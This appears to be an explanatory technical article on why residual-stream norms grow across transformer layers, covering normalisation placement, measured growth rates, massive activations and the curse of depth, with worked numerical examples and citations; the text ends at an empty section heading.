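# Norm growth across transformer layers, and why edits that change activation magnitude can make a language model incoherent

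## What are the residual stream, its norm and the normalisation layers?

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Each token position has a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, which a stack of layers revises before the model turns it into a prediction. In most models the vector's norm, or length, grows as it passes through the layers. Researchers who alter these vectors, or the weights that produce them, usually change the norm too, and the altered model sometimes produces repetitive or meaningless text. Whether the change in norm causes this depends largely on normalisation, an operation that rescales the input to nearly every layer.

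### The residual stream

A transformer's embedding matrix holds one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the row for the current token becomes the starting vector, x(0). Each layer then has two sublayers. The attention sublayer gathers information from the current and earlier positions in the text, while the MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) works on each position alone. Each sublayer computes a new vector and adds it to the old one. The running total is called the residual stream, and each added vector is called a write. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes both sublayers as components that read from the stream and write back to it.

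In the most common design the update is

x(l+1) = x(l) + F(Norm(x(l)))

x(l) is the stream at one token position as it enters sublayer l. F is the sublayer with its learned weights. Each layer has two sublayers, attention and MLP, so a 32-layer model runs the update 64 times. Norm rescales a copy of the vector as input to the sublayer, and the term F(Norm(x(l))) is the write. (Attention also uses the normalised vectors of earlier positions, which the formula leaves out.) Because the first x(l) on the right is outside Norm, the model carries the stream forward at its full, unnormalised length. After the last layer, the model normalises once more, multiplies by an output matrix to get one score per vocabulary token, and converts the scores into probabilities. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) describes the same scheme for the Llama 3.1 and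 Qwen 3 models and calls a write a "contribution".

The final stream is x(0) plus every sublayer's write. But if someone adds a vector v to the stream halfway through the model, the final stream will not be the old one plus v, because every later sublayer reads an altered input and computes a different write. The undated note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* traces this mainly to two non-linear steps, the one inside the MLP and the normalisation itself, and warns that an additive architecture does not guarantee that additive edits will behave predictably.

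What a layer writes to the residual stream does not necessarily last. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine similarity between what neighbouring layers add to the stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. In five of the seven model families studied, the average for adjacent layers was around −0.2 over about 100,000 tokens, so each layer in those models tends to undo part of what the previous one wrote. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models do not show this pattern.

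### Norm and direction

The norm of a vector is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. For x = (9, 3, 3, 1), the squares sum to 100, so the norm, written ‖x‖, is 10. Dividing x by its norm gives its direction, (0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1), which has length 1, and multiplying that direction by the norm recovers x.

The norm and direction can also change separately. Doubling x = (9, 3, 3, 1) gives (18, 6, 6, 2), which has norm 20 and the same direction. Reversing the order of the coordinates gives (1, 3, 3, 9), which has norm 10 and a different direction. Most edits change both. Adding (0, 0, 0, 4) to x gives (9, 3, 3, 5), which is about 11% longer than x and points about 21 degrees away from it. If a model misbehaves after such an edit, we can't tell from the misbehaviour alone which of the two changes caused it.

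### RMSNorm and LayerNorm

Most recent open models normalise with RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper form of an older operation, LayerNorm. It divides each coordinate by the root mean square of all of them and then multiplies by a learned number:

RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d) = ‖x‖ / √d

RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ / RMS(x)

Here d is the number of coordinates, and gᵢ is the gain for coordinate i, which starts at 1 and changes during training. For x = (9, 3, 3, 1), the root mean square is 10/√4 = 5, so with all gains at 1 the output is (1.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.2), which has norm √4 = 2. Before the gains are applied, the output of RMSNorm always has norm √d, which is 64 for a model whose stream has 4,096 coordinates. The doubled vector (18, 6, 6, 2) therefore gives the same output as x, which is why Patrawala and colleagues call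 the sublayers "blind" to the norm of the stream.

Gains of (1, 2, 1, 0.5) change the output to (1.8, 1.2, 0.6, 0.1), which has a norm of about 2.25 and a different direction from x. But the gains are fixed after training and are the same for every token, so they cannot restore the lost information about the length of x. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) notes that the gains can be folded into the weight matrices of the attention sublayer that follows, which leaves only a projection onto a sphere.

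Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. *ArchSpace* (2026) lists a value of 10⁻⁶ for Qwen3.5 and OLMo 3, which is far too small to matter for a vector like x.

LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates first:

LayerNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ · (xᵢ − μ) / σ + bᵢ

where μ is the mean, σ the standard deviation and bᵢ a learned offset. For the same x, μ is 4 and σ is 3. With gains of 1 and offsets of 0 the output is (1.67, −0.33, −0.33, −1.00), again with norm 2. In geometric terms, as Ferrando and colleagues explain, the subtraction removes the part of the vector that lies along (1, 1, …, 1), and the division then sets the length of the remainder to √d. A vector whose coordinates already average zero gets the same treatment from both operations, offsets aside. Zhang and Sennrich guessed that the rescaling did the useful work and that the subtraction was dispensable.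 Their experiments, on translation and image tasks among others, bore this out: RMSNorm matched LayerNorm in quality and cut running time by between 7% and 64%.

### Where the normalisation sits

The original 2017 transformer used post-norm, in which the update is Norm(x + F(x)). The model adds the sublayer's output to the stream and then normalises the total, so the stream returns to a standard size after every sublayer and its norm cannot build up. *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that repeatedly normalising the main path can weaken the gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust the weights, before it reaches the early layers. Pre-norm normalises the input to each sublayer instead, and has since become standard, according to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (Kan, Li and colleagues, 2025). Because pre-norm does not rescale the running total after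 each sublayer, the stream's norm grows with depth.

Some recent model families normalise each sublayer's output before adding it to the residual stream. The first generation of Google's Gemma was purely pre-norm, but later generations normalise both the input and the output of each sublayer (*Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers*, 2026). OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, normalises the outputs instead of the inputs (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025).

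| Design | Update | What the sublayer reads | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | Norm(x + F(x)) | The stream, which the previous step has normalised | The 2017 transformer |
| Pre-norm | x + F(Norm(x)) | A normalised copy | Llama 3, Qwen3.5, Gemma 1 |
| Input and output ("peri-norm") | x + Norm(F(Norm(x))) | A normalised copy | Gemma 2, 3 and 4 |
| Output only | x + Norm(F(x)) | The raw stream | OLMo 2, OLMo 3 |

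Papers label normalisation layouts inconsistently, so the formula matters more than the label. Kim et al. and Kan et al. both class OLMo 2 as peri-norm, although its sublayers have no normalisation on their inputs. *LayerRoPE* (2026) classes it as post-norm, with a footnote distinguishing it from the 2017 design, and *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) uses "post-sublayer-norm". An OLMo 2 sublayer receives the stream at its actual length, so any finding that depends on pre-norm models normalising that length away needs a separate check before it is applied to OLMo 2.

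In the last three designs, the stream remains an unnormalised sum. Normalising each write limits how much a single sublayer can add, but the total can still grow large enough to cause practical problems. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes an extra scaling factor in every block, meant to keep activations within the range of a 16-bit number format.

### The length of an activation and the size of a matrix

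People who edit models also refer to the norm of a weight matrix, usually the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is computed like the norm of a vector, so it is easy to confuse with the norm of an activation. However, an activation's norm varies across tokens and layers, while a weight matrix's norm is fixed unless someone changes the weights.

An activation edit changes the residual stream while the model runs, typically by replacing x with x + v at a chosen layer. Steering works this way, and the model returns to normal as soon as the addition stops. A weight edit replaces a matrix W with W + Δ and saves the result, so it affects every later text. Locate-and-edit methods, which aim to change a single stored fact, compute a small Δ for one or a few MLP matrices. Sequential editing applies many such updates to the same model, one after another.

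A weight edit reaches the stream only through the writes that the changed matrix produces, and the size of the matrix is a poor guide to the size of those writes. Take a two-by-two matrix W that multiplies the input u = (1, 0) to produce a write:

| Matrix (rows) | Frobenius norm | Write for u = (1, 0) | Norm of the write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: (3, 0), (0, 4) | 5 | (3, 0) | 3 |
| Edit A: (3, 12), (0, 4) | 13 | (3, 0) | 3 |
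| Edit B: (4, 0), (0, 3) | 5 | (4, 0) | 4 |

Edit A multiplies the matrix's Frobenius norm by 2.6 but does not change this write, because u does not use the column that changed. The input (0, 1) does use it, and the norm of its write rises from 4 to about 12.6. Edit B keeps the Frobenius norm at exactly 5 but makes the write a third longer. Either could be called a "norm-preserving edit", A because it preserves the norm of an activation for one input and B because it preserves the norm of a matrix. The term is therefore unclear unless the writer specifies which norm is preserved.

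### How researchers measure coherence

A coherent model produces fluent, relevant text and keeps its general abilities. No single number captures that, and the usual measures can disagree.

Loss is the most direct measure. The experimenter runs the model over a text that someone else wrote, takes the probability the model gave to each actual next token, and averages the negative logarithms of those probabilities. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a loss of ln 4, about 1.39, and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Both measures are sensitive to small amounts of damage, but neither is computed from text the model generates, so a model can score tolerably on both while its own output gets stuck repeating itself.

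Fluency scores based on n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) are meant to detect repetitive loops. The experimenter lets the model generate text, counts how often each pair or triple of words occurs, and computes the entropy of those frequencies, −Σ f log₂ f, where f is each n-gram's share of the total. A passage with eight different word pairs, each occurring once, scores 3 bits, while a single repeated word scores 0. A low score is therefore good evidence of repetition, but a high score is weak evidence of coherence, because words in random order also score high.

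General benchmarks test whether the model can still answer questions. They are closer to what users care about than loss is, but less sensitive. Kim and colleagues trained models of 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on the same amount of text, varying where the normalisation was placed, and measured loss on samples of web text and accuracy on five multiple-choice benchmarks. The post-norm model had a loss of 5.38 and the pre-norm model 3.29, which are perplexities of roughly 217 and 27 if the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual. Average accuracy differed much less, at 45.5% against 53.7%, partly because a model that guesses still gets some answers right. On Winogrande, which has two options per question, the post-norm model scored 50.3%, about chance, and a model at that level can get much worse with no visible effect on its score.

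## How much do norms grow from layer to layer?

The norm of the residual stream rises with depth in most of the models that researchers have measured, but the rate and shape of the rise vary between models. If the norm starts at 100 and each of ten layers adds 10, it reaches 200, which is linear growth. If each layer adds 10% instead, it reaches about 259, which is exponential growth and appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Some models follow neither pattern, and the first token in a text usually behaves differently from the others.

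### GPT-2 and newer models

The first systematic account of the growth dates from 2023, when two researchers ran dozens of prompts through GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, and recorded the norm at each of its 48 layers. Between layers 5 and 41, the norm grew exponentially by a factor of about 1.045 per layer, or roughly 4.9 over those 36 layers. This rate does not apply to the first few or last few layers, and the averages exclude the first token.

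Because of this growth, a vector of fixed length added to the stream is smaller relative to the stream at later layers. In GPT2-XL, a vector half as long as the stream at layer 5 would be about a tenth as long as the stream at layer 41.

The same researchers compared GPT2-XL with other models. In most, the norm grew exponentially over long stretches of layers, but at different rates. In GPT-2 small and its compressed version, DistilGPT-2, the norm grew faster than exponentially, so the percentage increase per layer rose with depth. In some models from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, the norm fell. Growth is therefore a common result of training, but the pre-norm design does not guarantee it.

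Measurements on newer families also vary. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) gives growth factors for three models, each over a limited range of layers:

| Model | Total growth over the range | Measured growth per layer | Growth per layer in a fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 4.3× | 1.111 | 1.137 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.5× | 1.077 | 1.107 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 4.4× | 1.326 | 1.291 |

The last column comes from a linear model of how the stream changes between layers, with the logarithm of the norm among its inputs. The linear model could have produced growth rates far from the measured ones, but all three are within about 3%. This is consistent with roughly exponential growth over these layers. However, the rates are averages, and the rate probably changes between layers in GPT-2 small. The rates also do not extend to the whole model. At 1.326 per layer, the norm grows more than fourfold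 in five layers and would grow more than 4,000-fold in 30.

*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that growth is consistently exponential across models. Its numerical example is unreliable, though, because it gives a norm for layer 31 of LLaMA-3.2-1B, which has only 16 layers. The shape of the growth can also depend on how long a model has trained. According to *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026), growth early in training can be approximately linear in the number of layers, because the vectors that layers add then point in nearly the same direction as the original embedding. In trained models, part of the growth may come from the weights, since *LayerRoPE* found that the learned gains increase with depth across 16 pretrained models.

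### How large is each layer's write?

The norms of the stream and the writes can grow at different rates. In GPT2-XL, the writes of both sublayers grew at about the same exponential rate as the stream, although the attention writes seemed to grow more slowly from around layer 30. In Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger and newer model, the writes grew more slowly than the stream.

Csordás and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths questions. They divided the norm of what each layer added to the residual stream by the norm of the stream before the addition. This ratio stayed fairly consistent through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle, especially in the attention sublayers, and rose again only in the last few layers. The stream's norm grew rapidly with depth, so a typical layer in the second half changed the stream proportionally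 much less than one in the first half.

The effect of a write on the norm depends on its direction as well as its size, so a smaller write does not always mean slower growth. For example, a write 30% as long as the stream raises the norm by 30% if it points the same way as the stream and lowers it by 30% if it points the opposite way. If it is at right angles to the stream, it raises the norm by only about 4.4%, which is close to the rate in GPT2-XL.

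Csordás and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between each write and the stream. In Llama 3.1 70B it was near zero at the first layer and then briefly mostly positive. Through the rest of the first half it was largely negative, so these layers tended to cancel part of what the stream already contained. It became positive near the middle, at about the same depth as the drop in relative size. The second half makes smaller writes relative to the stream, but they add to the norm more directly. These two changes have opposite effects on the growth rate, and there is no reason to expect one exponential rate to hold across both halves.

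Llama 3.1 8B and 405B showed the same drop near the middle. The Qwen 3 models were steadier, especially the 14B version. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers contributed less than the late ones. The cosine similarities were more consistent across models than the relative sizes. These results come from a small number of maths problems, so other kinds of text could give somewhat different ratios.

### How much do norms vary between tokens?

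So far the figures have been averages, which are only useful if tokens at the same layer have similar norms. The usual measure of this is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, calculated it for seven models as part of a study of steering. They used ten collections of text, including news, code, stories and scientific papers, and measured the norm three-quarters of the way through each model:

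| Model | Last token of the prompt | All tokens of the prompt | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6% | 365% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 9% | 126% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8% | 140% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 9% | 150% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 8% | 221% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7% | 479% | 11% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 53% | 100% | 21% |

At the last token of the prompt, norms in the Llama and Qwen models have a spread of only 6% to 9%. Gemma's spread is about six times as wide and depends heavily on the text, ranging from 17% on biomedical questions to 88% on scientific papers. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that Gemma's architecture, which they call post-norm (Gemma 2 normalises both the input and the output of each sublayer), causes this, but they did not test it.

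*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) found no such difference. It measured the norm at the last token of 40 prompts and found a spread of only 2.3% to 3.6% in seven models, including 2.7% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The prompts probably account for much of the disagreement. Guda's were short questions with almost identical instructions to answer in one word, so the last token and its context barely changed from one prompt to the next, while Aparin and Gaintseva's texts had little in common. Neither study ran both sets of prompts through the same Gemma model, so a difference between model sizes remains possible.

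Guda attributes the tight clustering partly to the normalisation layers, which he says constrain the stream's norm. In a pre-norm model this can't be the direct reason, because normalisation rescales only the copy that a sublayer reads. He also argues that the length of a random vector with many independent coordinates varies little, and less as the number of coordinates grows. The measured spread did shrink with width at about the predicted rate, but in most of the models it was still two to three times as large as independent coordinates would give.

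Steering methods usually alter the activations of generated tokens. The norms of these activations vary by 11% to 16% in the instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models, and by 90% in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Preserving norms during generation therefore requires each token's own norm, because rescaling every activation to the layer's average would increase some norms and decrease others.

### The first token

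Across all tokens of the prompt, the ranking in the table reverses. Gemma has the smallest spread and Qwen2.5-7B the largest, at 479%. Aparin and Gaintseva trace this to the first token, whose norm in the Llama and Qwen models can be far larger than the others. A single token can produce figures of this size. If 99 tokens have a norm of 10 and one has a norm of 1,000, the mean is 19.9 and the coefficient of variation is 495%.

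The first token's growth is also abrupt. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) report in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* that its norm peaks at 310× at layer 2 in Llama-3.1-8B and at 11× at layer 7 in Gemma-3-12B. In GPT2-XL, its growth rate was also very high in the early layers, then followed a different pattern from the other tokens' rates. The first position can attend only to itself, so if a model always begins with the same start-of-text marker, the vector at that position is the same for every text.

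Including the first token can change a study's result. Gahtan and colleagues measured how similar the residual stream is at different layers, averaging over the tokens of 10,000 passages, and compared the result with a theoretical reference value. The result was below the reference for 15 of their 16 models and about 17% above it for Gemma-3-12B. Gemma also fell below the reference when they excluded the first token or rescaled every token's vector to the same length before averaging, so its apparent difference from the other models came from the norms at that one position.

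### Massive activations

Most of the first token's norm comes from very few coordinates. Researchers call these massive activations, and they sometimes also occur at punctuation or other delimiters. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) cites a 2024 definition that requires an absolute value above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. Small models have the same pattern at lower values, so the paper tracks the largest coordinates at the token where they appear instead of applying these thresholds.

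That token is usually an attention sink. The weights that an attention head gives to the available tokens must sum to one, so when no token is relevant, most of the weight goes to one with little content. McClendon and colleagues studied how the large coordinates at this token develop during training. They trained three models of 51 to 380 million parameters and analysed saved checkpoints of Pythia, a series of open models from EleutherAI.

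Chance largely determines which coordinates become massive. Three training runs of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, identical except for the random seed, had no overlap in their three largest coordinates. Within one run, however, the largest coordinates are established early. In the main run, the three coordinates that were largest at the end, after 143,000 steps, had been the top three since about step 4,000.

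Over the rest of training, the norm became concentrated in these few coordinates. The top three supplied 55% of the token's squared norm at step 16,000 and 99% by the end. The norm of all the other coordinates combined was then about a tenth of the whole vector's. The top three gained almost three times as much as the others lost, so the token's total norm also grew.

Weight decay, a training rule that shrinks the weights slightly at every step, limits how large the activations become. McClendon and colleagues trained their 51-million-parameter model close to its peak, then continued with and without weight decay. The median size of the coordinates kept rising without it. With it, the median fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate also declined, while the largest coordinate levelled off at a constant learning rate. Across runs with different amounts of weight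 decay, the largest coordinate's peak value was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the decay coefficient, so four times as much decay would about halve the peak.

The extreme concentration in Pythia may require long training. In the 51-million-parameter model, which trained on far less text, removing the largest coordinate changed the token's root mean square by only about 5%, because many other coordinates were nearly as large. The large coordinates in Pythia also partly substitute for one another. At step 16,000, removing any one of the top three lowered attention to the sink by at most 0.015, while removing all three lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of their separate effects.

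## Why do norms grow with depth?

Adding many vectors usually produces a longer one, so some growth in the residual stream's norm is expected. Exponential growth needs further explanation, because the norm can rise by a steady percentage at every layer only if later layers add larger vectors, even though normalisation gives every layer an input of the same size. Researchers disagree about why models learn to do this and whether it harms them.

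### Accumulation

Suppose that L sublayers each write a vector of length 1, in random and independent directions. The squared norm of the total is the sum of the squared norms plus a term for each pair of vectors, which is positive when the two point in similar directions and negative when they point in opposing ones. On average these terms cancel, so

E‖h₁ + h₂ + … + h_L‖² = 1 + 1 + … + 1 = L

and the norm is about √L. Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*, start from this calculation. After 16 writes the norm is about 4, and after 64 it is about 8. Each further write matters less, and the 64th lengthens the stream by under 1%. Even if every write pointed in the same direction, the norm would be L, which is linear growth. Writes of a fixed size therefore cannot produce exponential growth at all.

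Without normalisation, the norm of a residual network's stream could easily grow exponentially with depth. Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026) show this in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* using the variance of the stream's coordinates, which is proportional to the squared norm when their mean is zero. If a sublayer's output has c times the variance of its input, adding that output to the stream multiplies the variance by 1 + c. With c = 0.1, 48 such steps multiply the variance by 97 and the norm by almost 10. Pre-norm prevents this compounding because the sublayer's input no longer grows with the stream. Ji and colleagues present the result as an idealised argument for normalisation, and it does not predict how trained models behave.

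The starting weights do not have to produce much growth either. In *YuLan-Mini*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) trained a 56-layer model with 2.4 billion parameters. They made the initial output matrices smaller in proportion to the square root of the number of layers, and calculated that all the layers together would then add less than 0.28 to the variance. They also scaled up the embeddings so that the stream starts with a variance of 1, which means its norm initially rises by at most 13% from the first layer to the last. Most of the growth in models of this kind must therefore develop during training. In a smaller test model with default starting weights and a high learning rate, the variance rose in every layer during training, and fastest in the deepest layers.

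### Proportional writes

For exponential growth, each layer's write has to be a roughly constant fraction of the stream's current length. The fraction depends on the angle between the two. If r is the norm of the write divided by the norm of the stream, and θ is the angle between them, the growth factor g satisfies

g² = 1 + 2r cos θ + r²

When the write is parallel to the stream, cos θ is 1 and the equation reduces to g = 1 + r. When it is at right angles, cos θ is 0 and r = √(g² − 1). For the rate of 1.045 per layer in GPT2-XL, the first case gives r = 0.045 and the second gives r = √0.092, or about 0.30. The same equation covers the cases in between:

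| Cosine similarity between write and stream | Length of write needed for 4.5% growth |
|---|---|
| 1 (parallel) | 4.5% of the stream |
| 0.2 | 16% |
| 0 (right angles) | 30% |
| −0.2 | 56% |

These figures are for a whole layer, combining its attention and MLP writes. A fairly small increase in the cosine, from 0 to 0.2, almost halves the length required.

In GPT2-XL, the writes were too short to produce the observed growth if they had been at right angles to the stream, and would have produced far more if they had been parallel to it. They must therefore have been partly aligned with the stream, although the original measurements did not include the angle. In the first half of Llama 3.1 70B, many writes point against the stream, so writes there have to be longer to produce the same growth.

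### The overwriting hypothesis

The GPT2-XL researchers suggested that models learn larger writes because old information is hard to delete. To remove a feature from the stream, a layer has to write the same vector with the opposite sign and the right length. But the layer receives only the normalised stream, which does not contain that length. Suppose one token has a stream of norm 100 containing a feature of length 10, and another has a stream of norm 200 that points the same way, so its feature has length 20. The two streams are identical after normalisation, so the layer makes the same write to both. A write that erases the first feature will erase only half of the second.

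A layer can avoid the problem by writing new information with a larger norm. If the stream's norm grows by 4.5% per layer, a feature that no layer reinforces loses half its share of the stream in about 16 layers, regardless of the stream's starting norm. A later layer would have to amplify any feature that the model needs for longer.

Franke and colleagues give a stronger version of the argument. They reason that a layer can overwrite the stream only if its write is about as long as the stream. If every layer made a write of that length at right angles to the stream, the norm would grow by a factor of √2, or about 41%, per layer. The norm in GPT2-XL grows much more slowly, so each layer there can be replacing only a small part of the stream.

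However, many models do seem to delete information by subtraction, since Patrawala and colleagues found cancelling between neighbouring layers, and norms fall in some EleutherAI models. Subtraction is feasible if the norm at a given layer is predictable. In the instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models, the norms of generated tokens vary by only 11% to 16%, so a layer whose weights suit the average norm would typically be off by about that much. The GPT2-XL researchers had recognised this possibility. The hypothesis is more plausible for GPT-2, where neighbouring layers do not show the cancelling pattern, but even there the researchers described it as a guess about why the growth occurs, and they had better evidence about how it occurs.

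### Where do GPT2-XL's larger writes come from?

Given an input of standard length, a layer can make a larger write than earlier layers if its weights are larger or if its input points in a direction to which the weights respond more strongly. Two neurons that each output 1 if their coordinate is positive and 0 otherwise illustrate the second case. The inputs (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) both have length 1, but the outputs are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the second output is 41% longer. If deeper streams contain more features at once, they could similarly produce larger writes without larger weights.

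Each attention head multiplies the vectors it reads by a value matrix and then by an output matrix, so the product of the two matrices determines what the head can write. In GPT2-XL, which has 25 heads per layer, the Frobenius norms of these products rose approximately exponentially with depth, at about the same rate as the norms of the actual attention outputs. This favours the first explanation, that the weights grow with depth.

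The growth rates matched, but the sizes of the writes did not. When the researchers passed random vectors through all 25 matrices in a layer and added up the results, the total was about five times as long as the layer's real write. One possible reason they gave is that the calculation left out the attention pattern, and heads may give much of their weight to the first token, which may contribute little. The other is that random vectors may be a poor substitute for real ones.

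When the MLPs were given random vectors with the same mean and variance at every layer, the norms of their outputs grew exponentially between layers 30 and 43, at the same rate as with real inputs. Since the random inputs did not depend on the layer, the growth had to come from the MLPs' own parameters. But no individual weight matrix or bias vector had a norm that rose at the expected rate.

Neuron activation partly explains the growth. The share of neurons with a positive input rose exponentially from layer 5 to about layer 20, even when the MLPs received random vectors. When more neurons are active, the MLP's write is longer, and this effect would not appear in the norm of any single matrix. Random vectors activated about four times as many neurons as real stream vectors did, which is why they had produced writes that were too long. Because the exponential rise ended around layer 20, it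 cannot account for the growth between layers 30 and 43, which remains unexplained.

### Learned gains and weight decay

The gains applied after each normalisation could also make writes larger. The software used for the GPT2-XL analysis merges these gains into the next weight matrix, so some or all of the apparent growth in the attention matrices could be growth in the gains.

Training tends to favor using the gains. Weight decay penalizes matrices that grow exponentially with depth, but training code often exempts the gains from it. Using the gains also requires changing fewer parameters. GPT2-XL's stream has 1,600 coordinates, so doubling the input to an MLP requires changing 1,600 gains, while the same effect would require changing about 10 million weights in the matrix that follows.

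For this reason, Franke and colleagues proposed that the gains are the likely source of large writes. They checked a trained model with 0.5 billion parameters, whose matrices were subject to weight decay. The norm of the stream rose clearly with depth, but the growth of the gains was only "slightly correlated" with it. The gains therefore seem to be only part of the cause.

The gains can grow without weight decay. *LayerRoPE* trained its language models without it, and in a 1.3-billion-parameter pre-norm model, the last layer's gains still reached about twice the size of the first layer's.

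### Do the gains encode depth?

*LayerRoPE* interprets the growth differently, proposing that the gains record how deep a layer is, much as rotary position embedding (RoPE) marks where a token is in the text. Its evidence comes from 16 pretrained models in nine families.

In Llama 2 7B, the vector of gains in front of each MLP grows at a nearly steady rate with depth, and it also rotates. Projected onto a plane, the gain vectors of successive layers trace an arc of about 143 degrees. About 99% of the coordinates follow almost the same upward path, so a single number that rises with depth describes most of the pattern. The rotation comes from the remaining 1%.

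The pattern is less general than the figure of 16 models suggests. Among the pre-norm models, it is unclear or absent in the gains before the attention sublayers. The MLP gains of Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 7B do not clearly show it either, and in Phi-2 the gains rotate but do not clearly grow. These models also work well, so a model does not need an orderly progression in its gains to do so.

A regular relationship between the gains and depth also does not establish that the gains are a code for depth. If layers need longer writes as the stream grows, for any reason, the gains will tend to rise with depth. An observer could then estimate a layer's position from its gains, even if the model does not use them that way. Each layer has its own weights, which training can adapt to the layer's position without a separate label.

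The paper's training experiments are more informative. Its method replaces the separate gains of each layer with one shared vector, multiplied by a power of the layer number, (l + 1)^β, and rotated by an angle that also depends on the layer. It applies these gains to both the input and the output of each sublayer. In a model of 134 million parameters that normalised both inputs and outputs, the method reduced the loss from 3.072 to 3.025. Changing only the magnitude achieved about four-fifths of that improvement, and changing only the rotation about two-fifths. Restoring a separate gain vector for each layer did not lower the loss further. Most of the benefit therefore comes from a simple schedule for the size of inputs and outputs, which could help by controlling scale, whether or not it gives the model information about depth.

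### The curse of depth

If the stream keeps growing, early writes make up a shrinking share of it. One experiment on GPT2-XL tested how much those writes still matter by letting each layer read only the writes of the k layers before it. The loss was almost 9 with the smallest k and fell towards the normal value of 3.14 as k increased, most steeply between k = 10 and k = 25, so writes from more than ten layers back were still useful. It is harder to judge how far back writes stop mattering, because with k = 25 the restriction no longer affects the first 25 of the model's 48 layers.

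Late layers may have the opposite problem, that they barely change a residual stream whose norm is already large. Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*. They removed one layer at a time from Qwen3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek models, without retraining, and tested each resulting model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Removing a layer beyond about the 18th usually changed the score very little, while removing an early one often lowered it sharply. In BERT-Large, an older post-norm model that they tested on a different benchmark, the late layers mattered most.

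They also measured the angle between the stream at different layers, on a scale from 0 (same direction) to 1 (opposite directions). In Qwen3-8B, almost half the layers were within 0.2 of the one before, and in the final third of Llama 2 13B the distance approached zero. A distance of 0.2 is 36 degrees, which is not a small change for one layer. A write at right angles to the stream and 30% as long turns it by only 17 degrees, or 0.09. So the Llama 2 result is stronger evidence than the Qwen3 one that some layers do little.

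Sun and colleagues trained two models of 130 million parameters that differed only in where normalisation was placed. Removing almost any layer after the first barely affected the pre-norm model's score on ARC-Easy, while the post-norm model depended on its later layers. ARC-Easy is a set of science questions that mostly have four options, so chance is about 25%. Models of similar size in *LayerRoPE* scored only 35% to 38%, which leaves little room for a score to fall before it reaches chance.

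*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) compared pre-norm models trained at the same width but different depths. The variance at the last layer was higher in the deeper models. Individual layers in the deeper models were less useful, had less influence on the layers after them, and were more redundant. The deeper models also had more parameters, which could account for some of the redundancy.

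Sun and colleagues explain the curse through the derivative of a pre-norm layer, which describes how its output responds to small changes in its input. It is the identity matrix plus a term for the write, and the second term contains the derivative of the normalisation, which shrinks as the stream gets longer. If the stream is ten times as long, adding the same small vector turns it about a tenth as far, and the next write changes by about a tenth as much. In their analysis the effect of depth on the gradient has an upper bound of

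∏ (1 + A/σ_l + B/σ_l²)

where σ_l is the standard deviation of the stream at layer l, and A and B are constants. If σ grows exponentially, the added terms shrink so quickly that the product approaches a fixed limit. Very deep layers then do almost nothing except pass the stream on.

Two steps in this argument need care. First, Sun and colleagues show that the variance grows at least linearly and at most exponentially, which leaves a wide range. Taken as exact, their formula for the variance is

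σ²_{l+1} = σ²_l + σ_l

This adds slightly less than half a unit to σ at each layer, so the norm grows linearly. The formula allows exponential growth only as an upper limit.

Second, the constants A and B are the same for every layer. If the writes and their sensitivity to the input grow as fast as the stream, A should grow too, and the ratio A/σ need not shrink. The writes grew roughly as fast as the stream in GPT2-XL, but more slowly in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B. Late layers become weak when their writes grow more slowly than the stream, and the length of the stream alone does not determine whether they do.

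### Scaling down the normalised input

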